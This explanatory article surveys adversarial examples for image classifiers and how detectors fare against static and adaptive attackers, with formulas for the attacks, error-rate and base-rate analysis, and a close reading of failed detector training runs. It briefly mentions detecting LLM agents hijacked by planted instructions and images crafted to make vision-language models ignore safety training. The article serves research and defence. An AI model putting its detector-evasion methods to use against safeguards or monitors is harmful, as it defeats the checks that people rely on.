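# Detecting adversarial examples: why small perturbations are hard to learn to spot, and how detectors fare against informed attackers

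## What an adversarial example detector does and how it is judged

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine learning model give a wrong answer. The best-known one appears in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. They added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, had labelled correctly. GoogLeNet then labelled the picture a gibbon, with high confidence. The pattern changed each colour value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues reprinted the panda in their 2019 review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, and noted that the pattern shown beside it was amplified for display.

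More than a decade of work has not solved the problem. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined an ordinary network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly, but its robust accuracy, the share of images it still gets right under the worst alteration of a permitted size, was 0%.

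An adversarial example detector is a separate model or statistical test that labels each input as clean or adversarial. It leaves the classifier unchanged, whereas many other defences try to repair it. Detection may fail for two reasons. The detector has to learn a signal that people cannot see, and it may do no better than chance after training. If it does learn the signal, an attacker who knows about the detector may be able to avoid producing it. Early detectors scored well against attacks that weren't designed to evade them, but they fare worse against informed attackers.

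### How small is small

An image is a list of numbers. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. The perturbation δ is the list of changes the attacker makes to them. A norm turns that list into a single size, and two norms dominate this literature:

ℓ2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

ℓ∞: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|

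The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any single value. Two alterations can rank in opposite order under the two norms. Turning one colour value from fully off to fully on has a size of 1 under both. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 has an ℓ∞ size of 0.031 but an ℓ2 size of about 1.74. Neither norm matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

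The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation size the attacker may use. For CIFAR-10 the usual choice is ε = 8/255 under ℓ∞, which lets every colour value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. A budget is meaningful only for a stated norm, and a defence that works under one norm may fail under the other.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect of such small changes using a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, an attacker can change the sum by εmn by moving every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. With ε = 8/255 and n = 3,072, that is about 96m. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels, and if the weights are all equally large, it typically moves the sum by less than 2m. The attacker's perturbation has a large total effect despite being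 faint at every pixel, because all the changes push the sum the same way. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) reports that Tanay and Griffin dispute this explanation. They built classes of images on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples, and they instead blame class boundaries that are tilted and too close to the data, which would also make random noise a poor model of an attack.

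### How an attacker finds the perturbation

The attacks that matter here all use gradients. A classifier's loss J(x, y) is large when the network gives the correct label y of image x a low probability. The gradient ∇ₓJ lists how fast the loss rises as each colour value in the image rises. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights, but an attacker holds the weights fixed and uses ∇ₓJ to adjust the image.

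The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow and colleagues, does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Each colour value moves by exactly ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. The method takes little computation, but it is crude because it changes every pixel by the full budget and relies on the slope at the original image still holding at the edge of that budget.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the one large step with many small ones:

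x₀ = x,  xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₙ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Clip resets any value outside the budget or the valid range to the nearest limit. They moved each value by one brightness step per round, and their rule gives ten rounds for a budget of 8 steps. Because the attack recomputes the gradient each round, it can follow a curved loss and finds subtler perturbations than the one-step method. Metzen and colleagues added an ℓ2 version, which moves along the gradient itself and projects the image back to distance ε from the original whenever it gets farther away than that. Later papers mostly call attacks of this kind projected gradient descent, or PGD.

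Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round. Their attack has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest perturbation that works, by minimising

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′),  where f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The first term is distance. The second is a misclassification loss f, computed from the network's logits Z, which are the raw class scores before they are converted to probabilities. The attacker picks a wrong class t in advance, and f falls as the score of t rises relative to the highest score among the other classes. The constant κ sets how far ahead t must get before f stops falling. At κ = 0 the image only just crosses into the wrong class, and a larger κ makes the network more confident in its mistake. The constant c sets the weight of the loss relative to distance. If c is too small, the search stays near the original image and never changes the label. If it is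 too large, the search reaches the wrong class but distance has little effect on the result. Carlini and Wagner choose c by binary search, and in their comparison of loss functions they ran 20 rounds with 10,000 gradient steps in each. They also restart from several random points near the image, since a single descent can get stuck.

This matters for detection because different attacks leave different signals. The one-step method changes nearly every pixel by the same magnitude, while the Carlini-Wagner attack keeps the total change as small as it can. A detector trained on the first may have learned nothing that helps it detect the second.

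### What the detector adds to a system

Metzen and colleagues attached a small network to an inner layer of the classifier. This detector takes the features computed at that layer and outputs an estimated probability that the classifier's input is adversarial. Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Three use a second neural network, three use principal component analysis (which finds the main directions of variation in data) to look for statistical irregularities, two apply other statistical tests, and two check how the classifier responds after randomisation or blurring.

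In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) keep the classifier fixed and train a copy of it as a "verifier". The detector's score is one minus the probability the verifier gives to the class the original classifier chose. If the classifier outputs "truck" and the verifier gives "truck" a low probability, the score is high.

Whatever its design, a detector needs a threshold, and it flags any input whose score reaches it. The system's builder decides what happens next. The system can reject the input and return no answer, or fall back on a slower or more cautious method. It can also call for a person, as in the semi-autonomous machine that Metzen and colleagues have in mind, which switches off autonomous operation and warns the human that someone may be tampering. None of these responses recovers the right answer by itself, and all have drawbacks when the flag is wrong. Refusing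 one harmless photograph in twenty may be tolerable on a website, but a vehicle that hands over control that often is useless.

### What the attacker knows

A detector can work very well against one attacker and be useless against another, so Carlini and Wagner test each detector against three kinds of attacker.

A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that the detector exists and so targets only the classifier, which makes the attack static. This is the easiest test for a detector to pass, and a detector that fails it will also fail the harder ones.

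A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's design and all its parameters, and so can mount an adaptive attack, which tries to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time. The attacker usually includes the detector's score in the loss that the attack optimises, so that each gradient step serves both aims. Carlini and Wagner warn that the obvious choice of loss often makes a detector look much stronger than it is.

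A limited-knowledge attacker falls between the two. This attacker knows the detector's type and training method but doesn't have the trained detector or its exact training data. The attacker trains a substitute on similar data, attacks it, and relies on transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to fool another.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), a critical survey of research practice, recommends testing against attackers with full access where possible. In many deployments, attackers may lack perfect knowledge because, as Metzen and colleagues point out, a system often has to show users its classifications but can keep the detector's output internal. Secrecy is still a weak basis for a defence, since an attacker may be able to use a substitute for the detector. A detector that passes only the zero-knowledge test may be useful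 against careless attackers, but the result is not evidence of security against a determined one.

### Error rates, and why rare attacks spoil them

At a given threshold, a detector has a true positive rate, the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and a false positive rate, the share of clean inputs it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both. Many papers also report the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. This area is the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random clean one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

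A common measure of a detector is its detectability score, which is its accuracy on a test set that is half clean and half adversarial. Chance level is 50%. The score is a reasonable test of whether a detector has learned anything, but it poorly predicts how the detector will behave in use, where most inputs are harmless.

A detector that catches 95% of attacks and raises false alarms on 5% of clean inputs is 95% accurate on a test with equal numbers of each, and 95% of its flags are correct. If only one input in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 inputs include 100 attacks and 99,900 clean inputs. The detector catches 95 of the attacks but also flags 4,995 of the clean inputs, so only 95 of its 5,090 flags, or about 1.9%, are correct.

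The share of flags that are real is the detector's precision. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, write it for any attack rate π as

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With attacks this rare, catching more of them hardly helps: a perfect true positive rate would lift precision only to 2.0%. Cutting false alarms to 1% would lift it to 8.7%. For half of the flags to be real, the detector could afford a false alarm on only about one clean input in 1,050.

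Security researchers have long known this. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) considers a small computer installation with two intrusions a day among 100,000 events. Even if the system catches both, a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 means that only about 2% of alarms are real. Axelsson also cites studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships, which suggest that most people have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. Evaluations have been slow to take this into account. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations in a related field, the detection of AI agents hijacked through planted instructions. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied the share.

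The precision calculation has limits when attackers can choose how often to try, because the attack rate is then not fixed. An attacker who can submit many different attempts also needs only one to go undetected. Low precision matters less where responding to a flag takes little effort. Readers can reasonably ask for the true positive rate at a stated, low false positive rate. Vashagh and Razavi-Far, for instance, report it at false positive rates of 1% and 5%. Readers can use those figures to calculate the precision for their own attack rate.

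### How a detector learns, and how learning can stall

Metzen and colleagues first train the classifier as usual. They then run an attack on every training image, which gives a data set of twice the size, half clean (label 0) and half adversarial (label 1). Next, they freeze the classifier's weights and train the detector on this data set to minimise the cross-entropy. If p is the detector's estimated probability that an input is adversarial, the loss on that input is −ln p when it is adversarial and −ln(1 − p) when it is clean. The loss is therefore close to zero when the detector is confident and correct, but large when it is confident and wrong.

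Gradient descent lowers the average loss in steps. Each step computes how the loss on a new batch of images would change with each weight, then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces that loss.

A detector that has learned nothing has a recognisable loss. If it gives every input the same probability p, its average loss on balanced data is −½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p). This is smallest at p = ½, where it equals ln 2, or about 0.693. A network that finds no usable difference between clean and adversarial images tends to settle there, so a training loss that hovers at 0.693, with accuracy near 50%, is the usual sign of failure.

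Such a run may be stuck in a local optimum, as people often say, or it may have another problem, such as a plateau. A local optimum is a setting of the weights that no small change improves, even though a better setting exists elsewhere. The textbook chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning* illustrates it with the curve x·cos(πx) between −1 and 2, which has a shallow dip near x = −0.27 and a much deeper one near x = 1.09. Descent that starts in the shallow dip stays there. A plateau is a region where the loss is almost flat. The chapter's example is minimising tanh(x) from x = 4, where the slope is about 0.0013, so descent still moves downhill but in tiny steps.

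Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argue in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* that flat regions are a more common obstacle in large networks than local minima. At a local minimum the loss has to curve upward in every direction, which is very unlikely at a high loss when there are many thousands of weights. Saddle points, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others, are far more common, and the plateaus around them slow training and give the illusion of a local minimum. The argument rests partly on random functions and partly on experiments with small networks, so it gives strong reason to expect the same of any particular detector but doesn't prove it.

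A training curve that stays flat at a loss of 0.693 can have any of three causes. If the network is on a plateau, training longer, changing the step size or strengthening the training signal may be enough. If it is in a local optimum, small steps downhill will not get it out, and it needs a new starting point or enough noise to escape. It is also possible that no setting of the weights lets the network separate the two classes, in which case 0.693 is the best loss it can reach.

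## What detectors achieve against attacks that ignore them

### A small network attached to the classifier

Metzen and colleagues built their detector around a 32-layer ResNet, a common kind of image classifier, which correctly labelled 91.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images. They trained the detector, a small convolutional network, for 20 passes over 45,000 images and an adversarial version of each. They used another 5,000 images to pick the best version of the detector. In this first round of tests, the attacks ignored the detector.

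The perturbations were very small, with an ℓ∞ budget of 1 to 4 of the 255 brightness steps, at most half the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Metzen and colleagues used DeepFool as well as the one-step and iterative attacks. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear near the current image, steps just across the nearest class boundary, and repeats until the label changes. Because it stops as soon as the label changes, it tends to find smaller perturbations than an attack that uses a fixed budget.

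The detector reached a detectability above 80% on every attack that lowered the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% on every attack that lowered it below 10%. People could see no difference between the clean and altered images at any of these settings. For the same drop in accuracy, the one-step attack was the easiest to detect and DeepFool the hardest.

If one input in 1,000 were adversarial, a detector that is right on 80% of clean images and 80% of adversarial ones would raise about 250 false alarms for every attack it caught.

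Against the one-step and iterative attacks, the detector worked best when attached to a middle layer, where the network has computed fairly abstract features but still keeps them at the full resolution of the image. Against DeepFool, a later layer worked better.

Metzen and colleagues explain why a small network can detect adversarial examples by building on Tanay and Griffin's picture of tilted class boundaries, which lie close to the data and almost parallel to it. If the boundaries are like this, an attack only has to move an image a short way off the region that natural images occupy, towards a nearby boundary. A detector then only has to recognise images that have moved in one of those directions, rather than every kind of unnatural image.

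For a detector to learn much from an attack, the attack has to choose its directions consistently from one image to the next. Earlier results gave some reason to doubt that attacks would do this. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found single perturbations that fool a classifier on a large share of all images, which suggests regularity, but they had also found many such perturbations with little in common, so an attack might pick irregularly among them. Metzen and colleagues interpret their high scores as a sign that the attacks they tried do not. This interpretation is reasonable, but they did not test it separately.

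If the explanation is right, a detector trained on one attack should also work on others that choose similar directions. On CIFAR-10 this held only in part:

- Detectors trained on a small budget worked reasonably well on larger budgets of the same attack, but detectors trained on a large budget did poorly on small ones.
- Detectors carried over well between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ versions of the same attack.
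- Detectors trained on the iterative attack worked on the one-step attack and fairly well on DeepFool. Detectors trained on the one-step attack did not work well on the iterative one.
- Detectors trained on DeepFool did not generalise well to the other attacks.

Metzen and colleagues conclude that detectors transfer best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones. The last item on the list is an exception, since training on DeepFool, their strongest attack, transferred poorly to weaker ones. The pattern did hold in a second experiment, on ten classes from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Detectors trained on DeepFool scored between 81% and 91% on all five attacks, while one trained on the one-step attack fell from 89% on its own attack to 61% on the ℓ2 version of DeepFool. Training on the strongest available attack is therefore not reliably the best choice,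 which seems to depend on the data and the classifier.

### Other signals a detector can use

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argue in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* that adversarial images must follow a different distribution from the training data, because otherwise the classifier would get them right. A statistical test with enough samples should therefore find the difference. Classifiers also make mistakes on ordinary images, which weakens the argument. Grosse and colleagues accept that even a real difference between two large groups may not reveal which group a single image came from.

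Their test compares two groups of images by the maximum mean discrepancy, the largest gap between the groups' average values over a family of smooth functions. On MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, 50 images from the one-step attack were enough for a confident result. Even with 500 images, the test failed to detect an attack against decision trees that changes about one pixel per image.

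Grosse and colleagues retrained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial inputs so that it could judge images one at a time. On MNIST, the new network put at least 99.8% of one-step images in that class. It caught 84% of images from the saliency-map attack (JSMA), which makes large changes to a few pixels chosen for their effect on the output. They ran both attacks against the retrained network itself, so this was a slightly harder test than a purely static one. But the smallest budget for the one-step attack was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 51 of 255 brightness steps, far more than Metzen and colleagues allowed. The extra class also lowered accuracy on clean digits from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

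Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate network to tell adversarial images from clean ones. They report an accuracy above 99%, but also limits on how well the method generalises.

Other detectors use the classifier's hidden features without training a network on them. Feinman and colleagues measure how close an image's features are to those of the training images in the class that the classifier chose:

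density(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) · Σ exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²), summed over the training images s in Xₜ

Here t is the chosen class, Xₜ is the set of training images in that class, h(x) is the output of the last hidden layer, and σ sets how quickly the influence of a training image fades with distance. The detector flags an image whose density is low. The idea is that an adversarial image of a panda that the classifier labels a gibbon should not have quite the same features as an image of a real gibbon.

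Local intrinsic dimensionality, which Ma and colleagues proposed as a signal, depends on how an image's neighbours are spaced. In a space of d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows roughly as rᵈ. If r₁ to rₖ are the distances from an image to its k nearest neighbours in feature space, an estimate of d is

LID(x) = −[ (1/k) · Σ ln(rᵢ / rₖ) ]⁻¹

Natural images are thought to lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. An adversarial image lies off that surface, so its neighbours should spread out in more directions and give a higher estimate of the local dimension.

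Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features h(x) lie from a class average μ, while allowing for the way clean images vary:

M(x) = (h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)

In this formula, Σ is the covariance matrix of the clean features. A shift of a given size produces a larger distance in directions where clean features vary little. Lee and colleagues, who introduced the detector, compute the distance at several layers and combine the results with learned weights.

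Another family of detectors changes the input and checks whether the classifier's output changes too. Feature squeezing, by Xu, Evans and Qi, reduces the number of colour levels or smooths the image. A natural photograph usually keeps its label, but a perturbation made of many tiny, exact adjustments may not survive. Tian and colleagues train a second classifier on spatially transformed images and compare its outputs with those of the first. They expect the two to disagree more often on adversarial images, because those lie where a small shift in the class boundary changes the label. They call this sensitivity inconsistency. In a related method, Feinman and colleagues run the classifier many times with random units switched off (dropout) and flag images on which the outputs vary too much.

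### Signals that belong to the data set or the attack

Carlini and Wagner re-tested many of these ideas with their own smallest-perturbation attack, which still ignored the detector. They also tested a detector by Li and Li, which applies principal component analysis to the hidden layers and passes the result through a chain of simple classifiers. The table gives the share of adversarial images detected, with the false positive rate where Carlini and Wagner state it.

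| Detector | Simpler attacks | Carlini-Wagner attack, MNIST | Carlini-Wagner attack, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | near 100% | 98.5% | 70% at 40% false positives |
| Second network (Gong and colleagues) | near 100% | 98% | 70% at 40% false positives |
| Network on an inner layer (Metzen and colleagues) | 99% | not tested | 81% at 28% false positives |
| Principal components of hidden layers, first stage (Li and Li) | 80% at 0% false positives | 62% at 37% false positives | 56% at 40% false positives |
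| Random dropout (Feinman and colleagues) | 96% at under 1% false positives | 75% | 95% |

Most of these detectors did much worse on CIFAR-10 than their first results had suggested. A false positive rate of 40% makes a detector useless for almost any purpose, and Li and Li's full chain raised false alarms on 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images, even though Carlini and Wagner had trained it on examples from their own attack. The dropout method is the exception in the table. It did better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, but Carlini and Wagner don't report the false positive rate that goes with its 95% detection rate.

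The group test did no better. Using the maximum mean discrepancy, it found no significant difference between clean images and 100 images from the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it found none even with all 10,000 test images.

One of Carlini and Wagner's re-tests showed that a detector can look good on MNIST because of the blank border around the digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel had noticed that adversarial images put unusual weight on the last principal components, the directions in which the training data vary least. Carlini and Wagner found the same large difference on MNIST, but they also found that the last components consist mostly of pixels near the border, which are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 of the 784 components account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set. Ordinary attacks put slightly positive values in the border, and the detector was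 picking that up. The difference vanished on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank border.

The density signal detected the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10. When Carlini and Wagner compared each adversarial CIFAR-10 image with its original, the adversarial image had the higher density 80% of the time, so flagging low-density images would tend to flag the originals. They call this result surprising and don't explain it. One possible reason is that the attack pushes an image's features towards those of the wrong class, and the density score is higher when an image is close to the class that the classifier chose.

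A signal can also reverse between attacks. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, re-implemented the Mahalanobis detector in two forms, one tuned separately for each attack and one that assumes no knowledge of the attack. With a ResNet-34 classifier on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, both forms had an area under the curve of 0.92 on the one-step attack. The identical scores suggest that the second form was in effect tuned on that attack. On PGD images, the tuned form scored 0.92 but the other scored 0.13. A score that far below chance means that the detector usually ranked clean images as more suspicious than adversarial ones. With another classifier, ConvNeXt-Tiny, the untuned form scored 0.98 on PGD.

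### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Researchers now commonly train a detector on one attack and test it on others, which is a better test than those in most early papers. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces each image to 51 hand-designed numbers, which small conventional classifiers use to decide whether the image is adversarial. Of these numbers, 39 describe brightness gradients and nine describe how the image's energy is spread over fine and coarse patterns. Accuracy was at least 97.8% when training and testing used the same attack, and ranged from 86.2% to 99.6% on attacks the detector hadn't seen.

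In the test that produced the lowest of those figures, the area under the curve was 0.992. The detector ranked the images almost perfectly but misclassified about one in seven, because the threshold that suited the attack it had trained on was wrong for the new one. Anyone deploying a detector must fix a threshold before the new attack arrives, so the area under the curve on unseen attacks can make a detector look more useful than it would be.

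Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that clean and adversarial images are linearly separable in their feature space. The proof builds its dividing line from a single image and its adversarial version, so it shows only that a line exists for each pair. This is much weaker than showing that one line works for every image.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports a similar experiment. After training on one-step and PGD images, the detector reached 93.5% to 97.5% accuracy on four other attacks and caught at least 98% of the adversarial images. If the test sets were half clean, it raised false alarms on roughly 5% to 11% of clean images.

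Several new detectors rely on CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space so that a picture lies close to a caption that fits it. Krakover and colleagues compare each image with ten captions such as "An image with noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels". They combine the ten similarities into one score, using 200 clean images to set the weights. The detector never trains on adversarial images and needs no access to the classifier. Some knowledge of attacks still influenced its design, because the researchers chose the captions by hand according to how well they performed on a validation set. The choice of captions matters a good deal, as "A noisy image" was useless against every attack.

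Across four classifiers on Tiny-ImageNet, this detector scored between 0.94 and 0.998 on the one-step attack, PGD and AutoAttack (a standard suite of strong attacks), but only 0.63 to 0.86 on the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool. Krakover and colleagues found that the perturbations from these last two attacks tend to follow the edges of objects in the picture, whereas the others look more like added noise. CLIP is sensitive to noise, so the detector works best on attacks whose perturbations resemble noise. Two simpler noise-based detectors in the same comparison scored almost exactly at chance on both edge-following attacks.

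A second CLIP-based detector seems to avoid this weakness. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) compare an image with a large set of general captions and summarise the similarities in 43 numbers. The numbers include measures of how evenly the similarities are spread over seven groups of captions and how much they change when the image is slightly blurred or shifted. A small network trained on PGD images scored between 0.90 and 0.998 on four unseen attacks, including 0.90 to 0.99 on the Carlini-Wagner attack.

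Differences in attack settings may account for part of the gap between the two CLIP-based detectors. Vashagh and Razavi-Far fixed the constant c at 5 and set κ to 10, so their version of the Carlini-Wagner attack was set up to produce confident mistakes rather than to find the smallest perturbation. Their ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 was also slightly more than 10 brightness steps, above the usual 8. Larger perturbations are generally easier to detect. When Yang and colleagues tested images designed to make vision-language models ignore their safety training, detection accuracy rose from 86.8% at a budget of 16 steps to 98.2% with no limit. The gap may also reflect a difference in training, since only one of the two detectors had adversarial images to train on.

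The choice of data set still matters as much as it did for MNIST. Vashagh and Razavi-Far include a simple baseline that uses only the model's confidence in its top answer. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack on Tiny-ImageNet, it scored 0.9998 with one version of CLIP, slightly better than their own detector. With the same version of CLIP, it scored 0.63 on STL-10, another set of photographs.

*GraphRectify* deals with a practical problem that arises for any detector that uses a classifier's inner features. When the owner replaces the classifier, the features change and the detector stops working. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, take features from four depths of the classifier and compress each into a node of 128 numbers. They link the nodes according to how similar they are, and train a graph network to score the result. After a change of classifier they keep the graph network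 fixed and train only the parts that translate the new features. Each translated node v also receives a small correction,

v′ = v + 0.1 · tanh(R(v, s))

where s is the matching node from the old classifier, run on the same image, and R is a small trained network. The tanh function keeps each number in the correction between −0.1 and 0.1, so the new classifier's features still dominate.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained the detector only on PGD images, and their final tests used four attacks that all tried to fool the detector as well as the classifier. Their figures are therefore not static results and are not comparable with the higher ones above. Averaged over three data sets, three changes of classifier and five amounts of training data, *GraphRectify* scored 0.877, against 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier. With only 1% of the training data, the detector trained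 from scratch did better, scoring 0.789 against 0.764. The old detector scored 0.299 when used on the new classifier without adaptation, another case of a signal that reverses when conditions change. At a fixed threshold *GraphRectify* was right 70.8% of the time, so here too the detector ranked images better than it classified them.

### What a static test measures

For an image x, A(x) is the set of all images within the budget that fool the classifier. A static attack picks one member of A(x) by a rule that doesn't depend on the detector. The static detection rate is the share of images for which the detector flags that member. Against the best possible informed attacker, the detector succeeds on x only if it flags *every* member of A(x), so its success rate cannot exceed the static rate and may be far lower.

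Testing on more static attacks narrows this gap very little. With a budget of 8 brightness steps, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, which allows as many as 17³⁰⁷² altered images, a number with 3,780 digits. Most of them won't fool the classifier, but five attacks supply only five examples per image. Those five are unlikely to be ones the detector misses, since nobody chose them for that. Examples it misses can be easy to find. On MNIST, for instance, Carlini and Wagner point out that an attacker could simply leave the border pixels alone.

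A poor result against attacks that ignore the detector is more informative than a good one, because a detector that fails this easier test can be ruled out. The 40% false positive rate on CIFAR-10 was enough to rule out the detectors concerned. A good result supports only the claim that a particular attack program leaves traces in a particular kind of image. When Metzen and colleagues let an attack also use their detector's gradient, detectability fell close to chance.

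Static tests show that a network can learn to spot perturbations that people cannot see, for many attacks and several kinds of image. They give little idea of how reliably training succeeds, because researchers usually report the run that worked. Carlini and Wagner's figure of 81% for Metzen and colleagues' design comes from the best detector they managed to train after trying different optimisers, settings and starting weights. One of Metzen and colleagues' own ImageNet detectors never did better than chance.

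## When detector training stays at chance level

The ImageNet detector that never beat chance was part of an experiment in which every other detector worked. Metzen and colleagues were testing whether their method would work on larger images and a different kind of network. They chose ten ImageNet classes at random, with 10,000 images for training, 2,848 for validation and 500 for testing. The classifier was VGG16, an older convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, with an added layer that kept only the scores for the ten classes.

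Metzen and colleagues attached the detector after VGG16's fourth pooling layer. Pooling layers shrink the grid of features by keeping only the largest value in each small block. The detector had five convolutional layers with 196 feature maps each. They trained it for 500 passes over the data, compared with 20 on CIFAR-10, and did not tune its design.

With brightness measured from 0 to 255, the ℓ∞ attacks had budgets of 2, 4 and 6, and the iterative ℓ2 attack had budgets of 400, 800 and 1200. Detectability was 85% or more except for the iterative ℓ2 attack with a budget of 400, where it stayed at 50%. Metzen and colleagues explain that the detector has to find very subtle patterns and that "the optimizer might get stuck in bad local optima or plateaus". They add that attaching the detector at another point, changing its design or using other optimiser settings might have worked better.

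### Evidence that the signal was there

The adversarial images at ε = 400 probably contained something detectable, even though the detector trained on them scored only 50%. The detector trained on the same attack at ε = 1200 classified these images and their clean originals with 78% accuracy. With 500 test images and an adversarial version of each, that is much too far above 50% to be luck.

If the two detectors had the same design, as the description implies, then there were weights that performed far better than the ones training found. A detector that is right 78% of the time, and gives each of its answers a probability of 0.78, has an average loss of about 0.53, compared with 0.693 for one that has learned nothing. The design could probably do better than 78%, because that detector wasn't trained for the smaller budget.

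The ℓ2 budgets look enormous next to the ℓ∞ ones only because they add up over the whole image. Metzen and colleagues don't give the image size, but VGG16 normally takes pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, which have 150,528 colour values. Dividing the budget by the square root of that number gives the root-mean-square change per value, a kind of average:

| ℓ2 budget | Average change per colour value, out of 255 |
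|---|---|
| 400 | 1.03 |
| 800 | 2.06 |
| 1200 | 3.09 |

The failed detector was therefore trained on changes of about one brightness step, half the size of those allowed by the next ℓ2 budget. But detectors did well on CIFAR-10, where the largest ℓ2 budget was 80, or only 1.4 steps per value, so faintness alone doesn't explain the failure.

### Other explanations for the failure

The ε = 1200 result shows that the chosen layer carries some usable signal. A different layer might still have carried a stronger signal and made training easier, since the best layer on CIFAR-10 depended on the attack.

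Overfitting is harder to rule out. The detector had roughly 2.3 million weights and only 20,000 training inputs, half of them clean, so it may have memorised the training images instead of learning what distinguishes the two classes. It would then have done very well on the training set and no better than chance on new images. The same amount of data was enough at ε = 800 and ε = 1200, but those perturbations were stronger and may have been easier to learn than 20,000 individual images. A fainter perturbation may not be, and generally takes more examples to learn. The CIFAR-10 detectors had 45,000 training images, over four times the 10,000 clean images used here.

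The learning rate is another possible cause of the failure. Metzen and colleagues used 0.0001 throughout, and it worked for every other attack, but a flatter loss may need a different step size. An unlucky set of random starting weights may also have caused the failure.

Three measurements would largely distinguish between these explanations: the training loss, the results of repeated runs from different starting weights, and the result of training on ε = 400 images starting from the ε = 1200 weights.

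| Explanation | Training loss | Repeated runs | Starting from the ε = 1200 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau or poor local optimum that most runs meet | stays near 0.693 | most fail | accuracy holds at 78% or rises |
| One unlucky start | stays near 0.693 | most succeed | accuracy holds or rises |
| Overfitting, or too little data | falls well below 0.693 | most fail | training loss falls while test accuracy drops |
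| Unsuitable learning rate | stays near 0.693 or jumps about | most fail until the rate changes | depends on the rate |

Metzen and colleagues report none of the three. Their conclusion that the attack is detectable in principle is sound. They also attribute the failure to optimisation, which is plausible, but overfitting would explain the published figures about as well.

### A second group's trouble with the same design

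Carlini and Wagner attached the CIFAR-10 version of the detector after the classifier's first group of layers and trained it on images from their own attack. They found the training "very difficult and highly sensitive". Their best detector caught 81% of attacks and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images, for an accuracy of 76.5% on balanced data. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, it would raise about 345 false alarms for each attack it caught.

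These perturbations were about as faint as those in the failed ImageNet run. Their average ℓ2 size was 0.169 with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, or about 0.8 of a brightness step per colour value.

The images were the same each time, so if training is highly sensitive to the choice of optimiser, settings and starting weights, at least some of the trouble lies in the optimisation. But Carlini and Wagner also tried a larger detector, more regularisation (penalties that discourage overfitting), other layers, and several detectors combined, and none of these did much better. So even when training succeeded, the design may not have been able to get far above 76.5% on this attack. They don't report how many runs failed or what the loss was in those runs.

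Wiyatno and colleagues say this contradicts Metzen and colleagues, who wrote that their training needed no careful tuning. The conflict is smaller than it seems, because Metzen and colleagues were describing a different procedure, in which the detector trains against an attack that adapts to it, and they used the iterative ℓ∞ attack rather than Carlini and Wagner's.

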